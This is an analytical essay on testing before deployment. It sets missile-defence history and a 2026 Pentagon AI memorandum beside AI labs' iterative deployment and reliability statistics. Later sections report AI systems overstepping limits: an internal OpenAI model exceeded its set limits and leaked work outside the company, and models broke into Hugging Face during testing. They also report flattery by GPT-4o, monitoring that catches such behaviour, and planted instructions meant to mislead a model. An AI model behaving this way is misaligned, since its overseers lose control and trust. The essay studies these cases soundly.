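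Aldridge later explained that he was assuming the military would fire several interceptors at one missile. He could have reached such a figure from the test record. The interceptor hit its target in five of eight attempts between October 1999 and December 2002, according to the list in the Arms Control Association's *GAO: Deployment Looms, But Missile Defense Remains Unproven*. If each shot has that same chance of hitting, p = 0.625, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n interceptors hits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 86% for two interceptors and 95% for three.

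The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions were doubtful. The five-in-eight chance would apply to a real attack only if the tests had resembled one, and Kadish himself called them "very scripted". Boese reports in *Pentagon, Levin Dispute Missile Defense Success, Testing* that the crew had programmed the kill vehicle with information about its target, and that the first intercept plan came from tracking a beacon attached to that target. Philip Coyle, Christie's predecessor, remarked that North Korea would not put a beacon on its missile.

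The formula's more dangerous assumption was that each interceptor's chance of hitting is independent of the others'. If one interceptor misses because of a random defect, the next may still hit. But a design mistake may cause every interceptor built to that design to miss in the same way, in which case firing three adds little.

### What happened after the interceptors went into service

A second GAO audit, also called *Missile Defense* (2004) and published in April, predicted that the system's effectiveness would be "largely unproven" when it went on alert that September. The first batch of equipment would cost $1.12 billion more than the agency had estimated a year earlier and would contain fewer components. Both the ground-based and sea-based interceptors had already had trouble with their kill vehicles, and the agency had not yet confirmed in flight that the repairs worked.

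GAO recommended independent and realistic testing of each batch. The Pentagon replied that formal operational testing was not required before full-rate production. That was a much weaker commitment than Spring had described a year earlier. A programme that uses research funds to put small batches of interceptors into silos can defend the country for years without reaching a full-rate production decision.

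By April 2012 the agency had installed all 30 interceptors it then planned, in two versions. It had found a design problem in the newer version while it was still in production. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) reported that the discovery had raised costs and delayed deliveries, and that the agency might have to refit interceptors already in the field. The cost of the flight tests to confirm that the newer version worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. The independence assumption leaves out this kind of fault, which lay in the design rather than in one badly made missile.

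During fiscal 2011, test failures forced the agency to suspend or slow production of three of the four interceptor types it was buying, including the ground-based one. GAO accepted that some concurrency was understandable and had delivered a first capability quickly. But the approach had also left the military with some equipment "whose capabilities are uncertain or impaired", and a running production line created pressure to keep building. The Pentagon accepted six of GAO's seven recommendations in full, but it would not agree to hold back further purchases of one sea-based interceptor until it had reported why that missile had failed a test.

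DOT&E later took a more favourable view. One of its annual reports, quoted in CSIS's *DoD Report*, found that the ground-based system had shown it could defend the country against a small number of intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles with simple countermeasures. By 2021 the military had 44 interceptors in place. This is a real achievement, and close to the modest but improving defence the administration had promised in 2003. But it is weak evidence of whether the 2004 interceptors would have worked at the time.

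The latest public findings, in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, are narrower. DOT&E credited the wider missile defence system with sustained regional operations during the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, and with using a new long-range radar to track a group of objects from a ballistic missile. A version of the Navy's Aegis system for the defence of Guam intercepted a medium-range target. The office put further information and recommendations in a classified report, so the public cannot compare the ground-based system's present performance with what Aldridge told Bayh.

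Of the claims made in 2003, the one about testing holds up best. The system did need real components in place before anyone could test it as a whole, although the military never had to rely on it in the meantime. The claim that some defence was better than none is harder to judge, because nobody has fired a long-range missile at the United States and no public estimate shows what the early interceptors could have done. The claim about experience needs the most correction, because although the system improved, the missile failures engineers learned most from happened in flight tests. The agency could have run more flight tests while keeping fewer interceptors on alert, and would then have had fewer to refit.

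### Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent the Pentagon's senior leaders and military commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, but officials also use it for agreement among offices. He could have been telling commanders to accept models that may not do what they want, or to act before everyone agreed. In both cases he ranked the two risks without estimating either, and he applied the same ranking to every use of AI in the department.

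The harm an error could do varies greatly among those uses. Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which had six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel. It had opened the month before, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If a model garbles a travel form, an afternoon is wasted and the form's author will probably notice the mistake, but if it gives an officer the wrong building as a target, the people inside may be killed.

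Hegseth calls his version of learning from use "continuous field experimentation". Units receive AI tools, report back within days and get updates faster than an enemy can adapt. There is a serious case for this in war, and some armies update their drones between battles. It can also be better than Rumsfeld's plan because soldiers use software every day, while interceptors almost never fly.

The strategy treats testing as an obstacle to fielding. Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, network approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The word "other" implies that testing is one of the policies that inhibit fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. The public text gives tasks to at least half a dozen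 senior offices but none to DOT&E, which Hegseth had cut back the year before.

Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that the plan measures success by how fast the department adopts new technology rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact" as well as of usage and speed, and a tool that often failed might score badly on impact. But he did not ask anyone to count errors. He also tied future funding mainly to the usage and impact figures, which gives project managers a reason to encourage use but no particular reason to look for faults.

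Rumsfeld's arguments are weaker for AI models. The Pentagon had to build missile defence before testing it, because the radars and silos did not exist. A commercial model exists before the Pentagon installs it, and testers can run it on old intelligence reports or in a simulated battle without putting it in front of a commander. Hegseth's list includes a project to improve such simulations. The alternative to a new model is also usually the previous model, whereas the alternative to interceptors was having none. By moving faster, the Pentagon therefore gains only the difference between two versions for a few months.

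That difference can still matter, because a defender with last year's model may be at a disadvantage if an adversary uses a newer one to find weaknesses in American networks. Older models also have flaws that newer ones don't. Waiting is risky too, but a commander can judge that risk only by asking what the newer model does better at the specific task.

### The 30-day rule and the law

In the memorandum's most specific order, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors so that the department can deploy the newest models "within 30 days of public release". Meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. The rule requires the department to be able to deploy a model in 30 days but does not oblige every unit to install it. Because usage figures decide budgets, however, units may feel they have to install it anyway.

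Before software can run on a military network, it needs an authorisation to operate, a decision that its security is good enough. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer who compared the rule with existing practice in April 2026, found that these approvals routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The Army may need a separate approval for equipment in the field, even after approving the same software for its office network. If a vendor released a model on 1 March and a better one every two months, the first model could be in use by the end of March under the rule. The usual process would delay it until between June and September, after the vendor had replaced it at least once.

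The usual process is therefore a poor fit for software that changes this quickly, and Hegseth had grounds for complaint. But an authorisation to operate mainly concerns security. It does not establish whether the model summarises an intelligence report correctly or how often it invents a source, so officials who speed up the approval still have to test for those problems separately.

Courtney concluded that existing processes could not meet the 30-day rule. The Barrier Removal Board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise, and one service's testers have no duty to accept another's results. He saw GenAI.mil as a possible solution. If officials approve the platform once, they may not need a full new approval for each model that runs on it. This would save months of repeated security work, but it would also make separate tests of each model more important, because the model's behaviour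 changes while the platform stays the same.

He proposed stricter checks for more dangerous tools. Chatbots and document tools would go through an automated certification in 72 hours. Tools that support missions, such as aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review based on another service's results. Anything critical to safety, including targeting, would need a full argument that it is trustworthy for its purpose, backed by test evidence. Most office software would easily meet Hegseth's deadline, while a targeting system would be allowed to miss it.

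It is hard to tell how far the department has carried out the rule, because there appears to be no public count of how many models arrived within 30 days and how many arrived late. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed for the seven projects, but these go to the Deputy Secretary in monthly reports. The department can give a very large workforce access to commercial models, as GenAI.mil shows, but the site's existence doesn't establish how old those models are or whether the department applies the rule on the classified networks where mistakes would matter most.

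Congress had meanwhile set duties that the board cannot waive. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, gave the department 180 days to write a security policy for AI, covering threats such as tampering with a model or hiding malicious instructions in its input text. By Courtney's account, section 1533 also required a team from across the department, by June 2026, to develop a common framework for assessing models, including performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. Other sections call for a steering committee on future AI and for "sandboxes", isolated environments for trying out models safely.

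The House and Senate committees' versions of the act also directed the department to bring in commercial AI, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, so Congress was not simply trying to slow the department down. The projects had to hold their first demonstrations by July 2026, but the assessment framework is not due until June 2027. For nearly a year, the department can therefore field AI tools before it has agreed on how to tell whether they are good enough. Courtney also found that the testing rules could let a system pass the department's performance tests and still fail under a deliberate attack, because the security rules and the operational tests are handled separately.

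The monthly reports will also concentrate on new tools rather than those already in use. The Pentagon's testing manual requires managers to detect and respond to changes in a fielded AI system's performance, and Courtney recommended automatic monitoring and quarterly reviews to make sure they do.

### What a month of public use can show

The 30-day rule may provide a safeguard that Hegseth did not spell out. By the time a model reaches the military, members of the public, often in very large numbers, will have used it for up to a month. If it crashes constantly or invents references in ordinary documents, they will probably have found out. The labs make a similar argument for releasing models to the public.

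The public's use of a model is useful evidence of how it will handle military office work. A sergeant who asks for a summary of a leave policy is making much the same request as an insurance company employee, and the model will probably make the same kinds of mistakes for both. The evidence gets weaker as military tasks become less like anything the public does. Few consumers ask a chatbot to reconcile a drone's video with an intercepted radio call, so a commander can learn almost nothing from consumer use about how often it gets that wrong.

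The military's version of a model may also differ from the public's. Hegseth ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use" and that the department use models free from usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. Contractors may also connect a model to classified databases or let it pass instructions to other software. Each of these changes can alter what the system does. GAO complained about missile defence in 2004 that no component had flown in its deployed configuration. The same complaint applies to a model that the public tested with one set of safeguards and tools and the military runs with another.

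People who trick a public chatbot often boast about it online, which lets the developer fix the flaw. But a foreign intelligence service that found a way to mislead a military model would have every reason to keep it secret until a war, so a month without public reports of attacks is no evidence that nobody has prepared one. The service might, for example, plant false instructions in documents that it expected American forces to capture and feed to the model.

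The last difficulty is getting feedback on the model's errors. A consumer who gets a bad recipe finds out after cooking it, but an analyst may never learn that a model left a name out of a summary. If an officer strikes the wrong building because of a mistaken identification, it may take an investigation to trace the error to the model. Even then, the record may be on a classified network that the vendor's engineers aren't cleared to read, while the same fault remains unnoticed in the public version.

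## The AI labs' argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI has released its models in steps since 2019, but the kind of step has changed. It released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions and GPT-3 to a growing number of customers. Since then, it has mainly treated each generation of models as a step, releasing it partly to learn how to make the next one safer. Evidence for one of these practices does not necessarily support the others. Unlike a public launch, a trial with a hundred customers lets a company learn about a model while it can still cancel the launch and avoid exposing the public.

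### From GPT-2 to a general principle

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, which was remarkable at the time. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and published one about 8% of that size. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

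In May the company named the approach "staged release". As *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) later described, the company would publish successively larger versions and assess the effects after each one. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the versions the public could not yet download. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell team's finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

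When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The stages had produced useful research, but they gave the company little control. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had published larger models. Although OpenAI could have cancelled later stages, it could not take back a version it had already released, because anyone could download it.

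It gained that control with GPT-3, which it began offering in June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. The company could monitor how people used the model and cut off their access. It started with a private trial and reported the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

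Deployment also led OpenAI to rethink one of its safeguards, a limit on the length of GPT-3's output. It had set the limit because people running earlier propaganda campaigns had written long articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, were the greater threat. OpenAI also admitted that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project, had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have, and had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

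In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". It proposed deploying weaker systems first, so that developers would not have only "one shot to get it right". That April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI promised to release new systems to a steadily broadening group of people. It had worked on the safety of GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and expected that later systems might need longer.

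OpenAI set out the theory behind iterative deployment in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It reasoned that if AGI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could practise for it only by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

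### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research and a co-author of both the 2019 announcement and the 2022 lessons, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as calling the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also said that none of OpenAI's caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

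The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of OpenAI's motive. The company's announcement listed familiar abuses such as spam and impersonation, and did not suggest that GPT-2 was practice for a sudden leap to AGI. The documents give less support to his account of the plan. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The staged release took shape in May, when the company revised its stance, as MIT Technology Review put it.

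Brundage cared about this history because he thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof for later releases. In his view, anyone worried about a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company would otherwise "just keep shipping". The delay was not necessarily a mistake just because GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless. If OpenAI had thought there was a 5% chance of serious misuse, waiting nine months could have been sensible, even though nothing would go wrong 19 times out of 20.

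Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, defended the delay on similar grounds in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that nobody knew in 2019 what GPT-2's effects would be, and that the point of iterative deployment is to find out while the developer can still turn the model off. He claimed that OpenAI had done this with GPT-2, which is too generous, since OpenAI could not recall the versions it had already published.

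### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model. It decided not to make the new model generally available and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic planned to use what it found to inform the release of future models and their safeguards, and it later released a related model.

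Soon afterwards, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Vetted partners got a separate model, Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026). *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days to help it deal with malicious use, but not to train new models.

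Google DeepMind gives learning from public use a smaller part in its safety plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) focus on harms big enough to significantly damage humanity, and write that "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". They recommend staged deployment to address mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing it would, as when an AI agent burns out a power line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance. They rely on tests, restricted access and monitoring to deal with people who misuse a model, or a model that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes.

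Google DeepMind's current protocols for severe risks are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before a model with critical capabilities goes on general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The governance body is part of the company, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

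The companies differ less in practice than in theory. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might limit some models to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the tools that an AI had developed. The companies mainly disagree over how much a developer has to know before testing a model on the public.

### Tests cannot anticipate every use

The case for iterative deployment starts from the limits of testing, and GPT-3 is good evidence of those limits. Testers in a lab don't have the motives of a spammer selling dubious medicines, so OpenAI was unlikely to learn how spammers would use its model by asking its own staff to imagine it. The company also found that academic benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, often failed to reflect the misuse it saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write text. Others measured a single narrow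 problem, such as gender bias about occupations.

Critics accept that tests miss problems but deny that this justifies a wide release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, saw the approach as an excuse for not testing properly in an isolated environment. Fortune noted that OpenAI's 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment, in which a small group tries a model before a larger group does.

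OpenAI can reply that it tests before release, and that it put GPT-3 through a private trial long before it ended the waiting list. Some problems appear only when many people with their own motives use a model, and even a lab that forecasts failure rates from past conversations must first have those conversations. This is a good reply when the harm is a spam campaign that the company can shut down but, as Shah and colleagues recognised, a poor one when a single successful attempt would be a disaster.

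The limits of testing therefore justify observing a model in real use, but they do not determine how many people should use it. A trial with a few hundred customers is also real use. A developer who wants to release a model straight to millions of people needs a further reason, for instance that the remaining failures are too rare to show up in a small trial and mild enough for the public to bear.

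### Society adapts better to gradual change

OpenAI's second reason, which it gave in 2023, is that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to experience AI, adjust the economy and write regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". A lab that kept its progress secret for ten years and then released a superhuman system would not give them that time.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that believed this would release one system, then wait for society to adapt and researchers to learn what they could from it before releasing another. He wrote that OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months, though nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

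Alexander also argued that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they attract money and effort to AI and so shorten the time left to make dangerous systems safe. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, although he suspected they had overreacted. Mowshowitz later made a similar point about ChatGPT. He thought its main effect was to trigger investment in AI.

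Alexander also gave the best defence he could find of the labs' speed, in three parts. A careful lab with a two-year lead should use it at the end, when researchers will have truly dangerous systems to study, rather than on early chatbots. Fast research now may also use up the easy improvements, so later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and easy for outsiders to notice. And a frightening but limited accident might prompt governments to act while there is still time.

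He doubted all of it. No lab had kept a large lead, since several companies had comparable language models a few months after OpenAI. The alignment researchers he knew already had more than enough to study in existing models. The plan also required companies to race now and become cautious later, when they would lose the most by it.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards his position. In a 2026 statement of its aims, it supported an organisation that could help countries take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed so that safety and society can keep up. Gradual change gives people time to adapt only if the intervals are long enough. Frequent releases make each change smaller but do not slow the overall change, and a single company can do little about the overall pace while its competitors continue.

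### Each system resembles the next

Lessons from one model help make the next one safe only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Google DeepMind also relies on this assumption, which Shah and colleagues define more carefully than OpenAI does. Their assumption of "approximate continuity" is that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Developers can then test their methods on each generation and notice when an assumption stops holding.

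Mowshowitz called this assumption "scary as all hell" in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*. In his reply to OpenAI, he named several releases that could already count as jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. He worries most about a change that makes existing safeguards stop working. He thinks this change will probably come just as failures become far more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both.

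Steady progress in a skill can produce this kind of jump. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model's chance of getting one step right doesn't depend on the others. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its attempts. If the next model gets each step right 97% of the time, it succeeds in about 54% of its attempts. Someone who measured only single steps would see a modest improvement, even though the attack had become more than four times as likely to succeed.

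Claude Mythos Preview is a real case of a large change between one model and the next. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in real software, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic found the overall change big enough to abandon its usual kind of release, even though the scores might look like continuous progress on the chart, since the failure rate only halved.

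The labs can reply that they don't need every lesson to carry over. OpenAI warned in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it also tests each new model. Many lessons still apply after a jump in one skill, since spammers who misused the last model will probably try to misuse the next. But Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and he was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small.

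Iterative deployment also needs AI to progress slowly enough for users to find one model's faults before the lab trains the next, and continuity as Shah and colleagues define it doesn't guarantee this. They explicitly assume no limit on how fast AI progresses in calendar time, because AI systems may come to speed up research. If users take two months to discover a problem and the lab takes another month to fix it, a lab that trains a new generation every six weeks will start the next model before it understands the last, however small the difference between them. OpenAI expects that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, so this could become a practical problem soon. Shah and colleagues suggest giving AI systems more of the safety work to keep up, which would help only if people could trust those systems to do it.

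Public use of a model can also change its successor in ways the developer didn't intend. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) examines training in which later models learn from outputs of earlier ones that users kept or shared. Users' choices then act as a hidden reward, which the paper warns could work against the model's safety training. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem in 2025, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Developers can avoid most of the problem by using conversations only to find faults, but if they also train on them, they have to check what the model is learning from users.

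### The developer will act on what it learns

A lab could be right about testing, society and continuity and still leave the public worse off if it ignored the results. Mowshowitz argues that iterative deployment is valuable only if the developer uses it partly to decide when to stop. In 2023 OpenAI promised to "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, but it did not say what evidence would persuade it that the balance had shifted.

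Many critics suspect that AI labs time their releases to keep up with competitors and use the philosophy of iterative deployment to justify the timing afterwards. Trager thought OpenAI's 2025 statement seemed to offer "potential future justifications" for actions that might not meet the company's earlier standards. The Decoder observed that learning from products already on the market suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, said when he left in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with that team said OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

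Anthropic has faced the same charge. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that two months later the company no longer considered Mythos too dangerous to release, just as businesses were starting to limit their spending on AI. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* makes a separate complaint, that under its own safety policy Anthropic should have published its assessment of the risks sooner. The post cites evidence that selected partners received the model well before the public announcement on 7 April.

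The timing of a release rarely proves such a charge. Two months could be how long it took to build the safeguards for Fable 5, for the business case to become urgent, or both. A company that sincerely believed in iterative deployment would publish the same essays as one that used it as cover, and would usually ship the same products. They would behave differently only when safety evidence called for an expensive delay.

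Until recently, that situation seldom arose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling severe risks, explained that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company's record up to then comes from a period when mistakes were mostly tolerable, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model.

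The better evidence comes from August 2026. Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released, did well enough in internal tests that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI explained that a model has these if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

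Later that month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI lost time in a competitive market through these pauses, which is evidence against the claim that it never lets safety delay anything. The pauses give weaker support to the case for learning from public use, because the warning about Astra came from tests before release. The company could therefore recognise a serious danger without first exposing its customers to it.

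### A long-running model inside OpenAI

The best recent case for learning from deployment involved only internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A small group inside the company used the model under monitoring, and it overstepped the limits they had set in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

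OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to retain them better. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's new monitor therefore checks the whole series and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it.

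OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier episodes with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since.

This is close to what Boehm wanted from a cycle of the spiral model, since OpenAI learned about a serious risk and dealt with it before committing to a wider release. It is also strong evidence that tests miss important failures and that a developer can act on what it learns from use. However, OpenAI did not say how many failures there were or how many episodes it replayed. It noted that a replayed model does not always attempt the same thing again, so some of the improvement may have been due to chance.

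The case gives less support to the continuity argument. The evaluations had missed the failures partly because OpenAI had designed those evaluations for models that worked for shorter periods. The new model's greater persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted, and experience with earlier models had not prepared OpenAI for the result. OpenAI noticed in time because few people had access and somebody was watching them. Mowshowitz had argued the year before that a developer can responsibly be far more aggressive with a closed deployment than with an open one, because it has better options when something goes wrong.

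Some of the model's work leaked even from the closed deployment. A better method for training small language models reached a public competition, although the model's instructions should have kept it inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the method, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, a competing model, produced one of them. Nobody was hurt, and the competitors gained a useful technique, but if the output had been harmful, pausing the model would not have recalled it.

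By 18 August OpenAI was describing internal work as a growing source of danger in its own right. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every training run or other use in which models could use tools. It extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

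## How rare failures escape tests and appear in use

OpenAI's long-running model passed the company's tests because those tests covered shorter sessions. A failure can also escape a well-designed test because it is rare and the test is short. Defenders of early release are right that millions of users will run into such failures. But because rare failures can take so much use to appear, passing a test or going a month without an incident proves very little about the worst failures.

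### One failure in a million

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million, at random. As with a salvo of interceptors, if p is the chance of failure in each conversation, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations therefore has about a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. If the public then has a billion conversations with the chatbot, the expected number of dangerous answers is p × n, or 1,000.

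In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this formula to the software that controls aircraft and industrial plants. Software failures involve chance because the inputs that trigger a fault arrive unpredictably, even though software doesn't wear out and a given fault is either in the program or not. Language models add another kind of chance because developers usually have them choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

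| Chance of failure per conversation | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal it | Chance that 1 million tests reveal it | Expected failures in 1 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 10 |

On the battlefield, too, an error that is unlikely in any one encounter can become likely over many encounters, as when large numbers of friendly aircraft flew near American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003.

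The formula depends on the number of conversations, not on who took part in them, so a million realistic simulated conversations would reveal as much as a million real ones. Developers therefore need real use to find a rare failure only if they cannot get the same exposure another way.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the 10,000 test conversations produce no failures at all. The developer still needs to know how high the failure rate could be. The chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so we can look for the value of p at which such a result would be only 5% likely:

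(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer needs three million clean conversations. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if the developer changes the model in response, the count strictly has to start again.

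Weapons testers have far fewer trials to work with. Ten interceptor tests in a row without a miss would still be consistent with a miss rate of 26%. (With so few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n.)

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similarly modest result by a different method. If an observer knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. An observer who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the design. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of running a million hours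 without failure, the observer would essentially have to believe before the test that it was that reliable.

All these bounds depend on the tests resembling real use and on the tester recognising failures. A tester who can't tell invented references from real ones will record none, however many the model invents.

### Why later improvements take longer

Systems usually become more reliable as engineers test and repair them, and the Pentagon has a standard way to track how fast this happens. In 1964 an analyst named Duane observed that if you plot a system's failures per hour so far against its total test time, both on logarithmic scales, the points tend to fall on a straight line. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, builds several methods on this observation. One is the Crow-AMSAA model:

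N(t) = λtᵝ

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. The failure rate is constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1 (the system is improving) and rises if β is above 1 (the system is getting worse). The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, given as λβtᵝ⁻¹ in *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a help page for the statistics program JMP.

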